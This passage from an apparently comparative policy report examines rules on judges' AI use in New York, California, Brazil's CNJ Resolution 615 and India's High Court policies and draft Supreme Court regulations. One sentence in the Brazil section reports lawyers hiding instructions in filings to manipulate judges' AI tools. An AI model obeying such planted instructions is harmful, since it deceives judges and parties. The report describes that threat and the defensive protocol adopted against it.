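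An approved list mainly controls where data goes. It would not have helped the tenant, because an approved tool can also omit a letter, though training might teach judges to expect that. The list is also hard to enforce, because administrators can limit the software on the courts' own computers but are unlikely to know what a judge types into her own phone.

Since June 2026, a separate rule has allowed New York lawyers to use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it, provided they review the papers carefully (New York State Unified Court System, 2026). The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* describes the two measures as an attempt at a uniform statewide minimum standard, but notes that questions remain about how courts will enforce existing ethical duties.

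In 2025 California's Judicial Council directed all 58 superior courts, the state's trial courts, to adopt policies on generative AI for judges and staff, but let them decide much of the content. The directive did not address training. Law360 reports that Contra Costa, Calaveras, San Francisco and Santa Clara counties made training compulsory, while Los Angeles County runs training but has not written it into its rules. California's trial courts have most of the local freedom that federal courts have, except that they must adopt a policy.

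New Jersey's court administrators built their own AI system and offer judges training in it. Delaware, Illinois and Arizona had also adopted AI policies by October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025). Despite Illinois's policy, as of June 2026 the Circuit Court of Cook County, which covers Chicago, had not yet offered guidance or resources to judges who wanted to experiment with AI.

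### Finding the rule that applies

Suppose a nurse sues a hospital for discrimination in federal district court. The evidence includes 2,000 pages of sworn interviews, and her lawyer wants to know whether the judge's clerks may use AI to summarise them.

The lawyer cannot read the national guidance. He could learn from Conrad's letter that clerks should verify AI output and that the local court may have approved certain tools for certain tasks. The district may have a policy, or it may have left the matter to its judges. The judge may have a chambers policy that she has only explained to her clerks in person. If the nurse loses and appeals, three other judges will hear the case, and each may have a different rule. In New York's state courts, the lawyer could read a single policy that applied to every judge in the case.

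Paul Drutz-Hannahs, who leads the federal judiciary's AI pilot, told FedScoop that the judiciary's federated structure is a strength because one court can test something and others can follow. The Ninth Circuit's work on handwritten appeals is an example. A mistake in one district's tool also stays in that district, and leaving each judge in charge of her chambers protects her independence in deciding cases.

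But courts can learn from one another's experiments only if somebody records the results. The Administrative Office told the Senate that it did not systematically track how judges nationwide respond to AI in parties' filings, although much of that happens in open court. It is unlikely to know more about AI use in chambers. The task force was considering an internal website where courts could share their AI uses and policies. Judge Rodriguez and two colleagues founded the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which offers training and a forum for questions. About 350 state and federal judges had joined by June 2026. Rodriguez called the courts "woefully deficient" in vetting AI tools and training judges to use them.

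The lawyer's problem could be solved fairly easily without changing the local rules. Many federal judges already post practice rules for lawyers on their court's website, and they could add a few lines about what their staff may do with AI. The Administrative Office could publish the national guidance immediately. The lawyer would then know what the clerks were allowed to do with the 2,000 pages, but he would learn whether they had used AI only if the judge chose to tell him.

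## Brazil: binding rules from the judiciary's own council

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), a judicial council, has issued a single set of binding rules on AI, including how judges may use it, for nearly every court in the country. The council wrote the rules itself, rather than Congress or a government ministry, and it can discipline the judges it regulates.

### A council that can discipline judges

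A constitutional amendment created the CNJ in 2004. Under Article 103-B of the constitution, it oversees the courts' administration and finances and checks that judges carry out their duties. It can issue regulations, review the legality of courts' administrative acts, take over disciplinary cases from individual courts, and transfer judges or remove them from active service. It does not hear cases, so it cannot reverse a judgment.

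Judges hold most of the seats on the National Council of Justice (CNJ), alongside prosecutors, lawyers and representatives of civil society. Ramos (2026) explains in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* that the outsiders are there to keep judges from protecting one another. The Supreme Federal Court upheld this arrangement in 2005 and ruled that the CNJ ranks below the court. Ferrari and colleagues confirm that the CNJ supervises every other court. The CNJ therefore cannot enforce its AI rules against the Supreme Federal Court, which runs VICTOR, a system that speeds up admissibility checks, even though the same person presides over both.

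The CNJ's resolutions are binding, unlike its recommendations. In 2022 it recommended a protocol for avoiding gender bias in judging, and in 2023 made it a resolution. In February 2025 it voted to censure a judge who had let a prosecutor insult the victim and a defence lawyer in misogynistic terms during a jury trial, partly because he had ignored the protocol. The penalty is on hold because he retired through ill health, but the case shows that a judge who breaches a resolution can face discipline.

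That power can put pressure on judges' independence in deciding cases. Ramos describes the result as "guided free conviction", meaning that judges stay free to decide but keep the CNJ's expectations and possible sanctions in mind. He does not think this violates their independence. The legal scholar Lenio Streck, whom he cites, doubts that an administrative resolution can prescribe how judges interpret the law. The Supreme Federal Court struck down a CNJ ban on asking the duty judge to extend a wiretap, but let the CNJ specify what a judge's wiretap decision must contain.

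The objection is weaker against rules on AI, because those rules mostly control the judge's tools. For example, a ban on uploading sealed files to public chatbots doesn't limit how a judge can rule.

### From Resolution 332 to Resolution 615

Brazil's courts had strong reasons to adopt AI early. According to Ferrari and colleagues, about 83.8 million cases were open in 2023, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. The courts also had the data, since litigants filed 97.2 per cent of new cases electronically in 2021, and Codex, the CNJ's central database, holds more than 337 million proceedings that developers can use to train models.

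In 2019, when Justice José Antonio Dias Toffoli led both the Supreme Federal Court and the CNJ, a handbook on AI in the judiciary described 14 early projects. The following year, the CNJ issued Resolution 332, one of the first sets of rules anywhere written specifically for AI in courts. It required human oversight and limited AI to a supporting role. Its drafters had the case-management tools of the time in mind, but within three years judges could use chatbots to draft rulings.

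The CNJ formed a working group on generative AI in 2023. From 25 to 27 September 2024 it held a public hearing, where judges, other legal professionals, experts, civil society groups, and public and private institutions suggested changes to the old rules. The council approved the new text on 18 February 2025. The CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) took effect 120 days after publication, in July, and repealed Resolution 332. Courts had twelve months from publication to make their existing tools comply. Judge Isabela Ferrari was a member of the working group, so the favourable account in Ferrari and colleagues' article comes partly from an insider.

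Ramos points out that Resolution 615 rests directly on the constitution and does not implement any statute. Other laws still apply, including the data protection statute and any general AI law that Congress passes.

### How a court rates a tool

The court that builds or buys a tool must rate its risk, preferably while testing it.

| Rating | Examples | What the court must do |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Predicting crime from someone's personality or behaviour to justify a decision; ranking people to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible; reading emotions from biometric data | Stop using the tool and record why |
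| High risk | Weighing evidence; classifying facts as crimes; reaching conclusions on how the law applies to the facts, including the amount of damage | Register the tool before development starts, assess its impact, audit it regularly |
| Low risk | Summaries, transcripts, anonymisation, finding precedents, drafting on the judge's instructions | Register the tool before putting it into use, review it periodically |

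The ban also covers any tool whose results nobody can review or change. The CNJ justifies the bans partly as a way to protect judges' independence. A Brazilian judge could not cite a score from a tool like COMPAS as a reason for a sentence.

Suppose a labour court wants to build a tool that estimates compensation for injured workers. Calculating damage is a high-risk use, so the court first registers the project in Sinapses, the CNJ's national platform for court AI. Where technically possible, it must use data that represent the workers affected and have the system log its operation. It must also explain in plain language what the tool is for and how it works, and take steps against bias. The court then carries out an impact assessment, which continues for as long as the tool is in use. Where possible, the public can take part, and representatives of the bar, the prosecutors and the public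 defenders (state-paid lawyers for people who cannot afford one) can follow the work and read the reports. The court publishes the conclusions in Sinapses.

If the tool turns out to undervalue injuries to women, the court must correct or suspend it. If the court cannot remove the bias, it must abandon the tool.

The tenant's summary would go through none of this, because the low-risk list includes summarising documents under human supervision and any task that merely prepares for a high-risk one. Producing a summary that leaves out the landlord's letter is therefore a low-risk use, although weighing the letter would be a high-risk one. Barboza and Buss (2026) argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* (Who decides what the judge sees?) that the resolution regulates AI's risks but leaves decisive stages of judging uncontrolled.

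The CNJ had a practical reason for this choice. If every summarising tool needed a full impact assessment, courts with millions of open cases might give up on the tools, or judges might use them without telling anyone. A middle course would be to rate summaries by purpose, keeping the low-risk rating for those that condense a file for the archive and giving a higher one to those that condense evidence for a judge.

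Each court rates the risk of its own tools, and a low rating saves it work. Because of this conflict of interest, the resolution lets a national committee change a rating or order an impact assessment.

The publication rules go further than those for England and Wales or the American federal courts. The CNJ must list on its website every AI application the courts develop or use, describe each in plain language, give its risk rating and mark any that a court has suspended. It must review the list at least once a year. Courts' electronic case systems must also show on their main screen which AI models they use, with the version and registration code of each.

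### Judges and their own chatbots

Judges and staff may use commercial chatbots, preferably through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court has no generative AI tool customised for the judiciary, a judge may take out a private subscription. Brazil's rules are looser on this point than New York's, which allow only approved products.

A judge who subscribes to generative AI must take training, tell her court about the subscription, check the output and remain fully responsible for the decision. The court passes the information about the subscription to the national committee. The supplier may not use the judiciary's data to train its models without authorisation. The judge may not use the AI for any banned or high-risk purpose, and she may use it on sealed documents only if they are anonymised first or protected by technical safeguards. When a court buys generative AI itself,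 it must also train staff before they use it, weigh the cost over the product's whole life and get the supplier to commit to complying with Brazilian law.

Judges interviewed for *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026), a report for the newspaper Folha, described very different ways of using AI. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a judge in São Paulo, reads the file and decides the case before he asks Claude to draft the ruling from one of his earlier templates. He refuses to discuss the merits with the chatbot beforehand because he thinks it would bias him. Roberto Corcioli Filho, who took over a civil court with a heavy load of repetitive cases, has written a general prompt for Gemini that includes the legal positions he usually takes. In repetitive cases he sometimes enters only that prompt, and then he and his staff check the result against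 the file and adjust it.

Madeira Dezem's method fits the low-risk category for drafting, which requires the judge's own instructions, especially on the merits. Corcioli's is harder to classify. His prompt contains his views on the law, so it arguably counts as instruction, but the software applies those views to the facts before he has settled the outcome. Judges with thousands of similar cases need to know whether that amounts to a conclusion on how the law applies, because it would then be a high-risk use, for which they may not use an outside chatbot.

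Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge in Guarulhos, generally encourages her staff to avoid AI and asks them to tell her when they use it. She explained that she knows each assistant's weak points and what to check in their work, whereas an AI text can look good and still be made up.

Under the resolution, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it, but the court's internal system must log the use automatically. A manual from the judges' school in Rio de Janeiro repeats both points, according to *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026). The logs are for statistics, monitoring and possible audits, and the resolution gives the parties no express right to see them.

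Only 5.5 per cent of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to CNJ data reported in Motta (2026), *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. The CNJ made disclosure in the decision optional, so the low figure is not evidence of misconduct, but it does show how little an optional rule achieves. Madeira Dezem thinks disclosure should be compulsory, because it is confusing when one judge mentions AI and another does not.

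The state court in Amazonas has gone further on its own authority. Its 26 appeal judges approved a resolution on 28 July 2026 that requires judges and staff to declare AI use in decisions, or in work that influences their content. According to *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado* (Júnior, 2026), people who fail to declare it can receive a notice or a warning, or ultimately face disciplinary proceedings. They need not declare spelling corrections, translation, routine procedural drafts or summaries made for organisational purposes. Somebody will have to decide which summaries are organisational, and judges who are short of time have a reason to interpret that exemption broadly.

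### The national committee

Resolution 615 created the National Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Judiciary to help the CNJ apply the rules. Its voting members are CNJ councillors, CNJ judges and staff, judges from different branches of the courts, and representatives of judges' schools and associations. The bar, the prosecutors, the public defenders and civil society each have a representative and a substitute, who may speak but not vote.

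The CNJ listed the members in its *Portaria Nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025), which it later amended. As of February 2026, the Supreme Federal Court's secretary for technology and innovation held the civil society seat, with a law professor as her substitute. The secretary may be well qualified, but a senior court official is an odd choice to represent people outside the courts.

In March 2026 the CNJ raised the number of its councillors on the committee from two to three. Under the CNJ's *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026), one of the three must be the councillor responsible for how the CNJ handles personal data. Outside members still have no vote, but lawyers and prosecutors who sit on the CNJ can vote if they join the committee as councillors.

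A month later the committee received its internal rules. The CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026) defines it as an advisory body, but it can order audits, set deadlines for corrections and change a tool's risk rating. Courts also need its permission before they use high-risk facial recognition. The full council can overrule any of the committee's decisions.

The voting rules make it harder to tighten control than to relax it. Raising a tool's risk rating takes an absolute majority of all voting members, so a few absences can block the increase, while lowering it takes only a simple majority of the voting members present. An impact assessment that would restrict a court's autonomy also needs an absolute majority. These rules are evidently meant to protect the courts' freedom to run their own technology, which the resolution repeatedly promises to respect.

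The bar, the prosecutors and other qualified outside organisations can petition the committee if there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights, and they can read the tool's impact assessment. The chair may reject some requests alone, but any proposal to close one from the bar, the prosecutors, the public defenders or a federal public body must go to the committee.

The committee met by video on 7 November 2025. According to the minutes, the CNJ's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025), members discussed a training course, which the judges' schools would be free to adapt, and planned guidance on prompts. They considered a request to share the courts' AI tools with lawyers and judged it premature until there was a secure environment. The federal government's legal office had asked for government lawyers to be included in the rules on impact assessments and committee membership, and the committee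 left that for a later revision of the resolution.

Two days earlier, the committee had written to the state, federal and labour courts asking them to list their AI projects within ten days, information that Sinapses should already have contained. The members noted that few courts were using the platform, agreed to reconsider its role, and proposed that courts describe their AI systems on their own websites.

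### What the courts run

The results of that exercise were due at the next meeting, on 28 November 2025. They do not appear to be public, so it has not yet produced an official count of the tools in use. Known examples come from every level of the system. The Superior Court of Justice, which keeps the interpretation of federal law uniform, has a system called Logos that writes case reports and drafts decisions. The court planned to train its justices to use Logos, according to *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* (Bonin, 2026). Rio de Janeiro's state court developed its own generative assistant, Assis.

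The court in Amazonas is developing Arandu Gabinete, a court-wide project that grew out of an AI tool from one judge's office. Staff working for Cezar Bandiera, an appeal judge in a civil chamber, built the tool, called José-40, to speed up their own work. The chamber had nearly 4,000 cases pending when he took over. *Desembargador implanta solução de IA que agiliza processos no TJAM* (Graça, 2026) reports that after a year of use the tool had significantly shortened the time cases took. That account relies on the people who built the tool, and cases can also move faster because a new team works harder.

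The court's AI governance committee has taken up the idea for other appeal judges. According to Gusmão (2026), in *Inteligência artificial vai acelerar processos no Tribunal de Justiça do AM*, Arandu will gather the information in a case, organise the file and give the judge's team a draft decision. Each team can adapt the drafts to its own writing style, and human supervision is compulsory. In July 2026 the committee was inviting judges to join a pilot.

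Under Resolution 615, organising a file is a low-risk use, and so is drafting if the judge has given instructions. But a tool that reads an appeal and offers a complete draft before the judge has formed a view may be producing its own conclusion on how the law applies, which is high risk. The rating depends on when the judge steps in, which the software's designers can influence but not guarantee. The committee that governs AI in the Amazonas court is also developing the tool, so it has a stake in how it is rated.

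### Looking for enforcement

Resolution 615 provides many ways to enforce its rules, but there is little public sign that anyone has used them. No audit report, suspended tool or list of courts that failed to report their projects appears to be public. The CNJ must mark any suspension on its published list, but that list depends on what courts register, and the committee found in November 2025 that few of them were using Sinapses.

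Part of the explanation is that the CNJ appointed the committee's members in August 2025, a month after the rules took effect, and the committee had no internal rules until April 2026. By then, the courts' twelve months to adapt their tools had run out. The members also serve part-time alongside their normal jobs, for no extra pay.

The committee monitors breaches but has no disciplinary power. If it finds one, it can set a deadline for correction and notify the body responsible, which may be the CNJ itself. Courts must report harmful incidents involving AI within 72 hours, and they are more likely to do so if the committee cannot punish them. But an incident reaches the committee only if somebody recognises it and is willing to report it. An assistant in a state trial court told Galf of a judgment that named witnesses who had never been part of the case. The office corrected it after one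 of the parties objected. The assistant also described a colleague who became much more productive with AI but made more mistakes, and whose superior was not checking the work carefully.

Logs have a similar weakness. The state court of Minas Gerais, the country's second largest by number of judges, has its own AI tool, which drafts texts and summarises documents. Judge Rafael Niepce, who heads the court's AI committee, said the tool records who used it, in which case and with what prompts. Auditors need that kind of evidence. But an assistant to another judge in the state said their office still uses ChatGPT and similar tools without telling the court, which an audit of the official logs would not detect. Since the court offers its own tool, the permission for private subscriptions probably no longer covers that office, and even a permitted subscription would have to be reported.

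The CNJ has acted faster against a threat from outside the courts. In June 2026, after news that lawyers were hiding instructions in their filings to manipulate judges' AI tools, it approved a protocol on how to prevent this. Courts and judges had good reason to cooperate, because the lawyers were trying to deceive them. They have less reason to register their own tools, which brings them scrutiny and little benefit.

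The council now also supplies AI tools. *Justiça usará IA para combater excesso de processos contra companhias aéreas* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that the council launched Atalaia, which identifies abusive lawsuits, in mid-2026. Airlines, which face large numbers of claims in Brazil, stand to benefit. Atalaia may be low risk if it only groups similar filings, but a system that profiles the people behind them would be high risk. A passenger with a genuine complaint about a cancelled flight could suffer if the software mistook her claim for part of a mass campaign. Her lawyer could ask the bar to petition the national committee, but the committee advises the council, which launched the tool and can overrule the committee.

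## India: High Court policies and a draft national regulation

Each of India's 25 High Courts supervises the courts below it, usually in one state, and the Supreme Court hears appeals from all of them. India has no single body like Brazil's National Council of Justice. The High Courts of Kerala and Gujarat have adopted binding AI policies under their own powers. In June 2026 the Supreme Court published draft regulations for every court in the country, but they are not yet in force.

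### Two High Courts write their own rules

The High Court of Kerala issued India's first policy on judges' use of AI on 19 July 2025. It covers the district judiciary, which consists of the state's trial judges and the employees who assist them. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, judges may never use AI to arrive at a finding, a relief (the remedy a court grants), an order or a judgment. Judges and staff must also attend training. Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) reports that the policy provides penalties for violations. The High Court treats a breach as a matter of staff discipline, so the policy is binding, unlike the guidance in England and Wales.

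The High Court did not need a statute to issue its policy. *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a submission to the Supreme Court by Mishra, Narain and colleagues from Jawaharlal Nehru University, traces the policy to two articles of the constitution. Article 227 gives a High Court superintendence over the courts and tribunals in its territory, and Article 235 gives it control over the district courts, including the power to discipline their judges. A database entry from Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools in District Judiciary*, classifies the document as an internal policy, which is accurate because the High Court was instructing people it already supervised.

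The policy does not bind the High Court's own judges. *Bench and Bot* (Jhalnia, 2025) points out that a trial judge who lets a chatbot write her findings risks discipline, while the judges who review those findings on appeal have no equivalent rule. A High Court has no comparable power over its own members, because the President can remove one only after a vote in both houses of Parliament. It could still have asked them to follow the same rules voluntarily.

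The High Court of Gujarat released a broader policy on 4 April 2026. According to Scroll's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making*, it covers judicial officers, registry staff, legal assistants, interns and administrators in both the High Court and the district courts. They may not use AI for judicial reasoning, drafting orders or preparing judgments, or when considering bail or sentencing. Officials and staff who break the policy may face disciplinary proceedings for misconduct. The High Court can rely on the same two articles as Kerala for the district courts, and Article 225 preserves its separate power to make rules for its own proceedings.

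The Gujarat High Court's policy allows AI for administration, translation, research and help with drafting, according to *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026). It is stricter on judgments than Brazil's rules, which treat drafting a ruling on the judge's instructions as low risk. But a judge who asks a chatbot to improve the opening paragraph of an order may struggle to tell whether this is help with drafting, which the policy allows, or drafting, which it prohibits.

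Under the Gujarat High Court's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*, whoever signs an AI-generated document is solely responsible for its errors, including those the tool made. Assistants who use AI must tell the judge and identify the output it helped produce. In the tenant's case, the judge would have known that software wrote the three-page summary, and she might have gone back to the file. Assistants have to tell only the judge, so the rule would not have informed the tenant. Gujarat's Chief Justice, Sunita Agarwal, said in May that the policy was meant to prevent anything that might erode public trust, not to prohibit AI, LiveLaw reports.

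### From white paper to draft regulations

The Supreme Court used AI long before it had rules for it. Its SUVAS tool dates from 2019 and translates between English and 19 Indian languages. SUPACE, a research tool for judges launched in 2021, was still a pilot five years later, according to National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026). AI also transcribes oral arguments, and a chatbot called Su Sahayak helps visitors to the court's website. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* notes that the court introduced these tools without an overall framework. Mishra and colleagues add that nobody has published an assessment of whether the tools achieved their aims or how often they make mistakes.

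In November 2025 the Supreme Court's Centre for Research and Planning published a white paper on AI and the judiciary. The paper, which is not binding, accepted AI for administrative tasks, translation and legal research under human supervision, but ruled out letting algorithms replace human judgment in verdicts. A few months later, news that a trial court had relied on precedents invented by an AI tool made the need for enforceable rules more obvious.

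A three-judge committee of the Supreme Court of India, chaired by Justice P.S. Narasimha, published the draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* on 3 June 2026. Its 57 regulations would apply to the Supreme Court, the High Courts, all lower courts, and the tribunals and statutory commissions that decide disputes. Courts could use AI for transcription, translation, legal research, summaries and many administrative tasks, with written approval.

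Those jobs include preparing the lists of hearings and deciding which cases come first. This is sensitive in the Supreme Court, where the Chief Justice, as "master of the roster", allocates cases to judges. Critics have long complained that the process is opaque. Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate, told Supreme Court Observer that AI could make it more transparent, but that the software would rely only on the pleadings, which lawyers write to suit their clients. If lawyers discover that the word "liberty" moves a case up the list, they will start adding it to their petitions.

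### A tool's route through the draft

If a High Court wanted to buy a product that summarises the files in tenancy appeals, the supplier would need written approval from the court's AI Committee before providing any service. The committee would consist of at least three High Court judges and a senior member of the AI Secretariat, a permanent office headed by a district judge. The supplier's contract would have to let the Secretariat inspect the system and its data, and bar the supplier from using court data for any other purpose. In *Governing AI In Indian Courts*, Singla (2026) calculates that a company selling to the whole country might need 26 separate approvals, one from the Supreme Court and one from each High Court.

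Before approving the summariser, the committee must require an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its training data, the risks of bias and invented content, its security, how people can understand its output, and what happens if it causes harm. The draft does not specify who writes the assessment. National Law University, Jodhpur, warns that suppliers could end up certifying their own products, and wants independent experts to review the assessments of high-risk tools. The committee may also order a trial in an isolated test environment.

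An approval covers only the purpose it names. If judges later wanted summaries of bail applications, they would need a separate approval with reasons. The Secretariat could clear administrative tools within 30 days if they use no personal data and resemble an approved product.

The draft also contains a "presumption" in favour of responsible adoption, and a committee that refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons. Mishra and colleagues object that this puts the burden of justification on the wrong side. Their point holds for the uses the draft lists, such as summaries, where a committee must justify refusing a tool but not approving it. The compulsory assessment reduces the problem, because the committee will at least have read about the risks. But judges with doubts about the summariser but little hard evidence would still find it easier to approve it than to refuse it.

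An approved tool goes into the court's AI register, along with its supplier, purpose, conditions, assessments, audits and incidents. The court publishes the register on its website, subject to data protection, confidentiality and security, so a cautious court could withhold much of it. Each High Court must also publish a yearly report on its tools, audit results and incidents.

The draft would require courts to inform the parties when an AI tool materially assists with managing a case or analysing documents in a way that may affect their proceedings. This duty covers summaries. The tenant would learn that software had summarised her file, and her lawyer could ask whether the judge had seen the landlord's letter. The English guidance, the American federal guidance and Brazil's resolution would not give her this notice. The notice would follow a standard form, but the Supreme Court did not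 publish the annexure containing that form with the draft, so nobody outside the court can tell how much the notice would reveal.

People who use an AI output must take reasonable care to check it, but the responsible officer may waive the check by recording reasons in writing. National Law University, Jodhpur wants this exception deleted because overburdened officers could use it to skip checks routinely.

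Courts must audit every tool at least once a year. The same university points out that suppliers may update cloud-based models weekly, so a tool may no longer behave like the one the committee approved. It proposes that any material update cancel the approval until the court reassesses the tool.

If the summariser was found to omit handwritten letters, the supervising officer would have to report this to the Secretariat immediately. The Secretariat would start remedial measures, inform the committee, and share the lessons with the other High Courts and the Supreme Court. The draft's definition of an incident includes a substantial risk of harm, so the officer would have to report the problem even if no tenant had yet lost her home. But reporting depends on an officer noticing the omission, which is the same weakness as in Brazil.

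The committee can suspend a tool that breaks one of the draft's absolute bans, but only after "due enquiry". The enquiry has no deadline, and the court does not have to switch the tool off in the meantime. Mishra and colleagues note that the draft also provides no penalty for the person responsible. A judge who secretly put a sealed file into ChatGPT would be using an unapproved tool and sending protected data outside the court, but any punishment would have to come from the ordinary disciplinary rules. Kerala's policy is firmer on this point than the Supreme Court's draft.

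### Absolute bans with exceptions

The draft lists nine prohibited uses and describes the prohibitions as "absolute and non-derogable", meaning that no authority may relax them. Several of the prohibitions contain exceptions.

| Prohibited use | What the wording still allows |
|---|---|
| Scoring people's risk of absconding or reoffending, their eligibility for bail or their credibility | No exception |
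| Predicting the behaviour of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers | No exception |
| Any use that may compromise the secrecy of judges' deliberations or their independence | No exception |
| Training AI on personal data | Training that the responsible authority has approved |
| Reaching a judicial outcome through AI alone | AI advice, if a human judge decides |
| Adjudication or sentencing by AI | Advisory output that a judge evaluates independently |
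| Using undisclosed or unexplainable systems | Uses that cannot materially affect anyone's rights or liberty |
| Surveillance of judges, lawyers or parties | Monitoring that a law specifically authorises |
| Submitting AI output as independent evidence | Submission with full disclosure |

The draft regulation's clearest ban is on risk scoring. An Indian court could not use a tool like COMPAS for bail or sentencing, even if the tool was accurate and a judge reviewed the score carefully. Brazil's ban is narrower, since it targets predictions from personality or behaviour. But the Indian draft regulates what courts do with AI, and National Law University, Jodhpur points out that police forces, forensic laboratories and tax authorities could still use AI to produce the reports they file. A police risk score could reach a bail judge as part of the prosecution's papers. The draft's general ban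 on profiling "in any Court process" might cover such a score, but a court would have to decide that.

On sentencing, the draft is looser than Gujarat's policy. It would let a judge ask an approved tool to suggest a sentence, provided she treated the answer as advice and evaluated the question independently. Automation bias does the most damage in this situation, because the tool has already given a number.

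The rule on unexplainable systems is also hard to reconcile with another regulation, which permits opaque tools under "heightened scrutiny" and restricts them in high-risk uses. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases there, considers the two contradictory. According to LiveLaw, the association argues that nobody can meaningfully trace how modern generative AI reaches an output, so a strict ban would rule out most current tools for high-risk work, and it would accept that result.

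The draft also bans predicting the outcome of disputes, but this ban is outside the main list. Mishra and colleagues argue that a Chief Justice could therefore relax it. The danger is smaller than they suggest, because a relaxation must not violate the draft's general principles, and the ban is in the same chapter as those principles. Moving it into the main list, as they recommend, would settle the question.

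### Judges supervising judges

A permanent Apex Body at the Supreme Court would sit at the top of the system and set minimum standards for all courts. It would have at least twelve members, six of them judges. The Chief Justice of India would nominate ten of the twelve, including the experts in finance and cybersecurity and at least one advocate. The other two would be a professor from the National Judicial Academy and a senior official from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The Chief Justice would also set the terms of service and removal for members who do not sit by virtue of their office.

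The government is the country's largest litigant, but it would have little control with one official among twelve members. Officials from the ministry and two other government technology bodies would also join the committee that advises on cybersecurity. Mishra and colleagues want any such officers formally released from their government jobs while they serve, so that they do not answer to a ministry and a court at the same time.

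The Chief Justice's influence is greater, and people disagree about whether it matters. National Law University, Jodhpur praises the Apex Body's mix of judges, technologists, academics and officials. Mishra and colleagues know of no judicial AI framework elsewhere that is so centralised, and they object that the draft lets the same institutions build tools and regulate them. Two committees under the Apex Body would "innovate, develop and deploy" AI to help judges decide cases, while the Apex Body would approve AI tools and receive the committees' recommendations. The state court in Amazonas has a similar conflict of interest, but it affects only one court, whereas in India a bad tool could spread nationally with the approval of the body that sponsored it.

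Outside auditors would not correct this, because the draft requires courts to conduct their audits "in-house". It forbids courts to share source code, algorithms or datasets with any third party for an audit outside the court's premises. Courts have good reason to be careful because they hold sealed files. But court staff may lack the skills to examine a complex commercial model, and Mishra and colleagues note that many AI systems run on cloud servers outside court premises. The rule also fits poorly with the draft's principle that high-risk uses need independent oversight.

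National Law University, Jodhpur suggests a practical compromise in which vetted outside auditors could test how a tool behaves without seeing its code. For the tenancy summariser, they could write fifty fictional files, hide a decisive letter in each, and count how many summaries mention the letter. The auditors would need no confidential data, and judges would learn more from the result than from an inspection of the source code.

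Complaints would also stay inside the courts. A person harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court that used the tool, and the draft provides no specific appeal against its decision. The court would be deciding whether it had itself broken an absolute ban, although courts routinely hear requests to correct their own mistakes, and the judge who knows the file can often act fastest. The tenant could not use this procedure, because summarising is a permitted use. The Apex Body could hear her grievance but only recommend action, and she would keep whatever remedies the general law provides, such as an ordinary appeal.

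The draft would let each court's Chief Justice relax most of the regulations for a particular court, tool or situation, with written reasons. The Apex Body would be notified within two weeks of the change. National Law University, Jodhpur wants consultation beforehand for high-risk uses. Alternative Law Forum, a lawyers' collective, lists excessive discretion and undefined consequences among its objections to the draft.

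### Whether the Supreme Court can bind the others

The draft cites no constitutional or statutory authority. Three articles of the Constitution are the obvious candidates. Article 145 lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own practice and procedure, subject to Parliament's laws and with the President's approval. Article 225 preserves each High Court's power over its own proceedings, and Article 227 lets each High Court supervise the courts and tribunals in its territory and make rules for them. The Supreme Court can overturn High Court judgments but does not run the High Courts, and none of these articles lets it write administrative rules for them.

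The advocates' association raised the same objection and also considered Article 142. That article allows the Supreme Court to make any order needed for complete justice in a case before it, but the draft came from a committee, not a case. The court has been more reserved about regulating the other branches of government. On 13 August 2026 it declined a request to issue guidelines on AI use by the central and state governments, and asked the central government to consider the petitioner's proposals (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*).

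The commencement clause partly avoids the difficulty. The regulations would take effect in a High Court and the courts below it only when that High Court's Chief Justice issued a notification, so in practice each High Court would opt in. The High Court's own powers under Articles 225, 227 and 235 could then support the rules, although the constitution gives those powers to the High Court and not to its Chief Justice alone. The harder problem is that the Apex Body could revise the "minimum mandatory standards" after a High Court had joined, and the High Court would be bound by standards it had not seen when it agreed.

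High Courts also have no deadline for opting in, and a Chief Justice may choose different dates for different provisions. For example, a Chief Justice could start with the encouragement to adopt AI and leave the audits for later. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes requiring every High Court to adopt the regulations within 24 months of the Supreme Court doing so, but imposing that duty would require the power over High Courts that is in doubt.

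Tribunals and statutory commissions are a further complication because statutes set their procedure and many depend on government ministries for their administration. Under the draft, other laws prevail where they conflict with it. A national tribunal with benches in several states might also be subject to the rules in one city but not in another.

Under the draft regulation, Gujarat's ban on AI in bail and sentencing could survive as a stricter local direction, which the draft allows if it is consistent with the national standards. But the draft also requires restrictions on AI to be reasonable and limited to the concern they address, and a supplier or a judge who favours AI might argue that a total ban goes too far. Singla doubts that the Supreme Court's framework would automatically prevail, since High Courts draw their authority directly from the constitution.

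After India's Supreme Court approved live-streaming of hearings, its technology committee wrote model rules that High Courts could adopt. Mishra and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with formal rules under Article 145 for the Supreme Court itself. This would have a sound legal basis, while the authority for uniform rules is doubtful. However, some High Courts may ignore the model rules. Singla notes that several still do not permit live-streaming, and others offer it only in selected courts or only to the parties.

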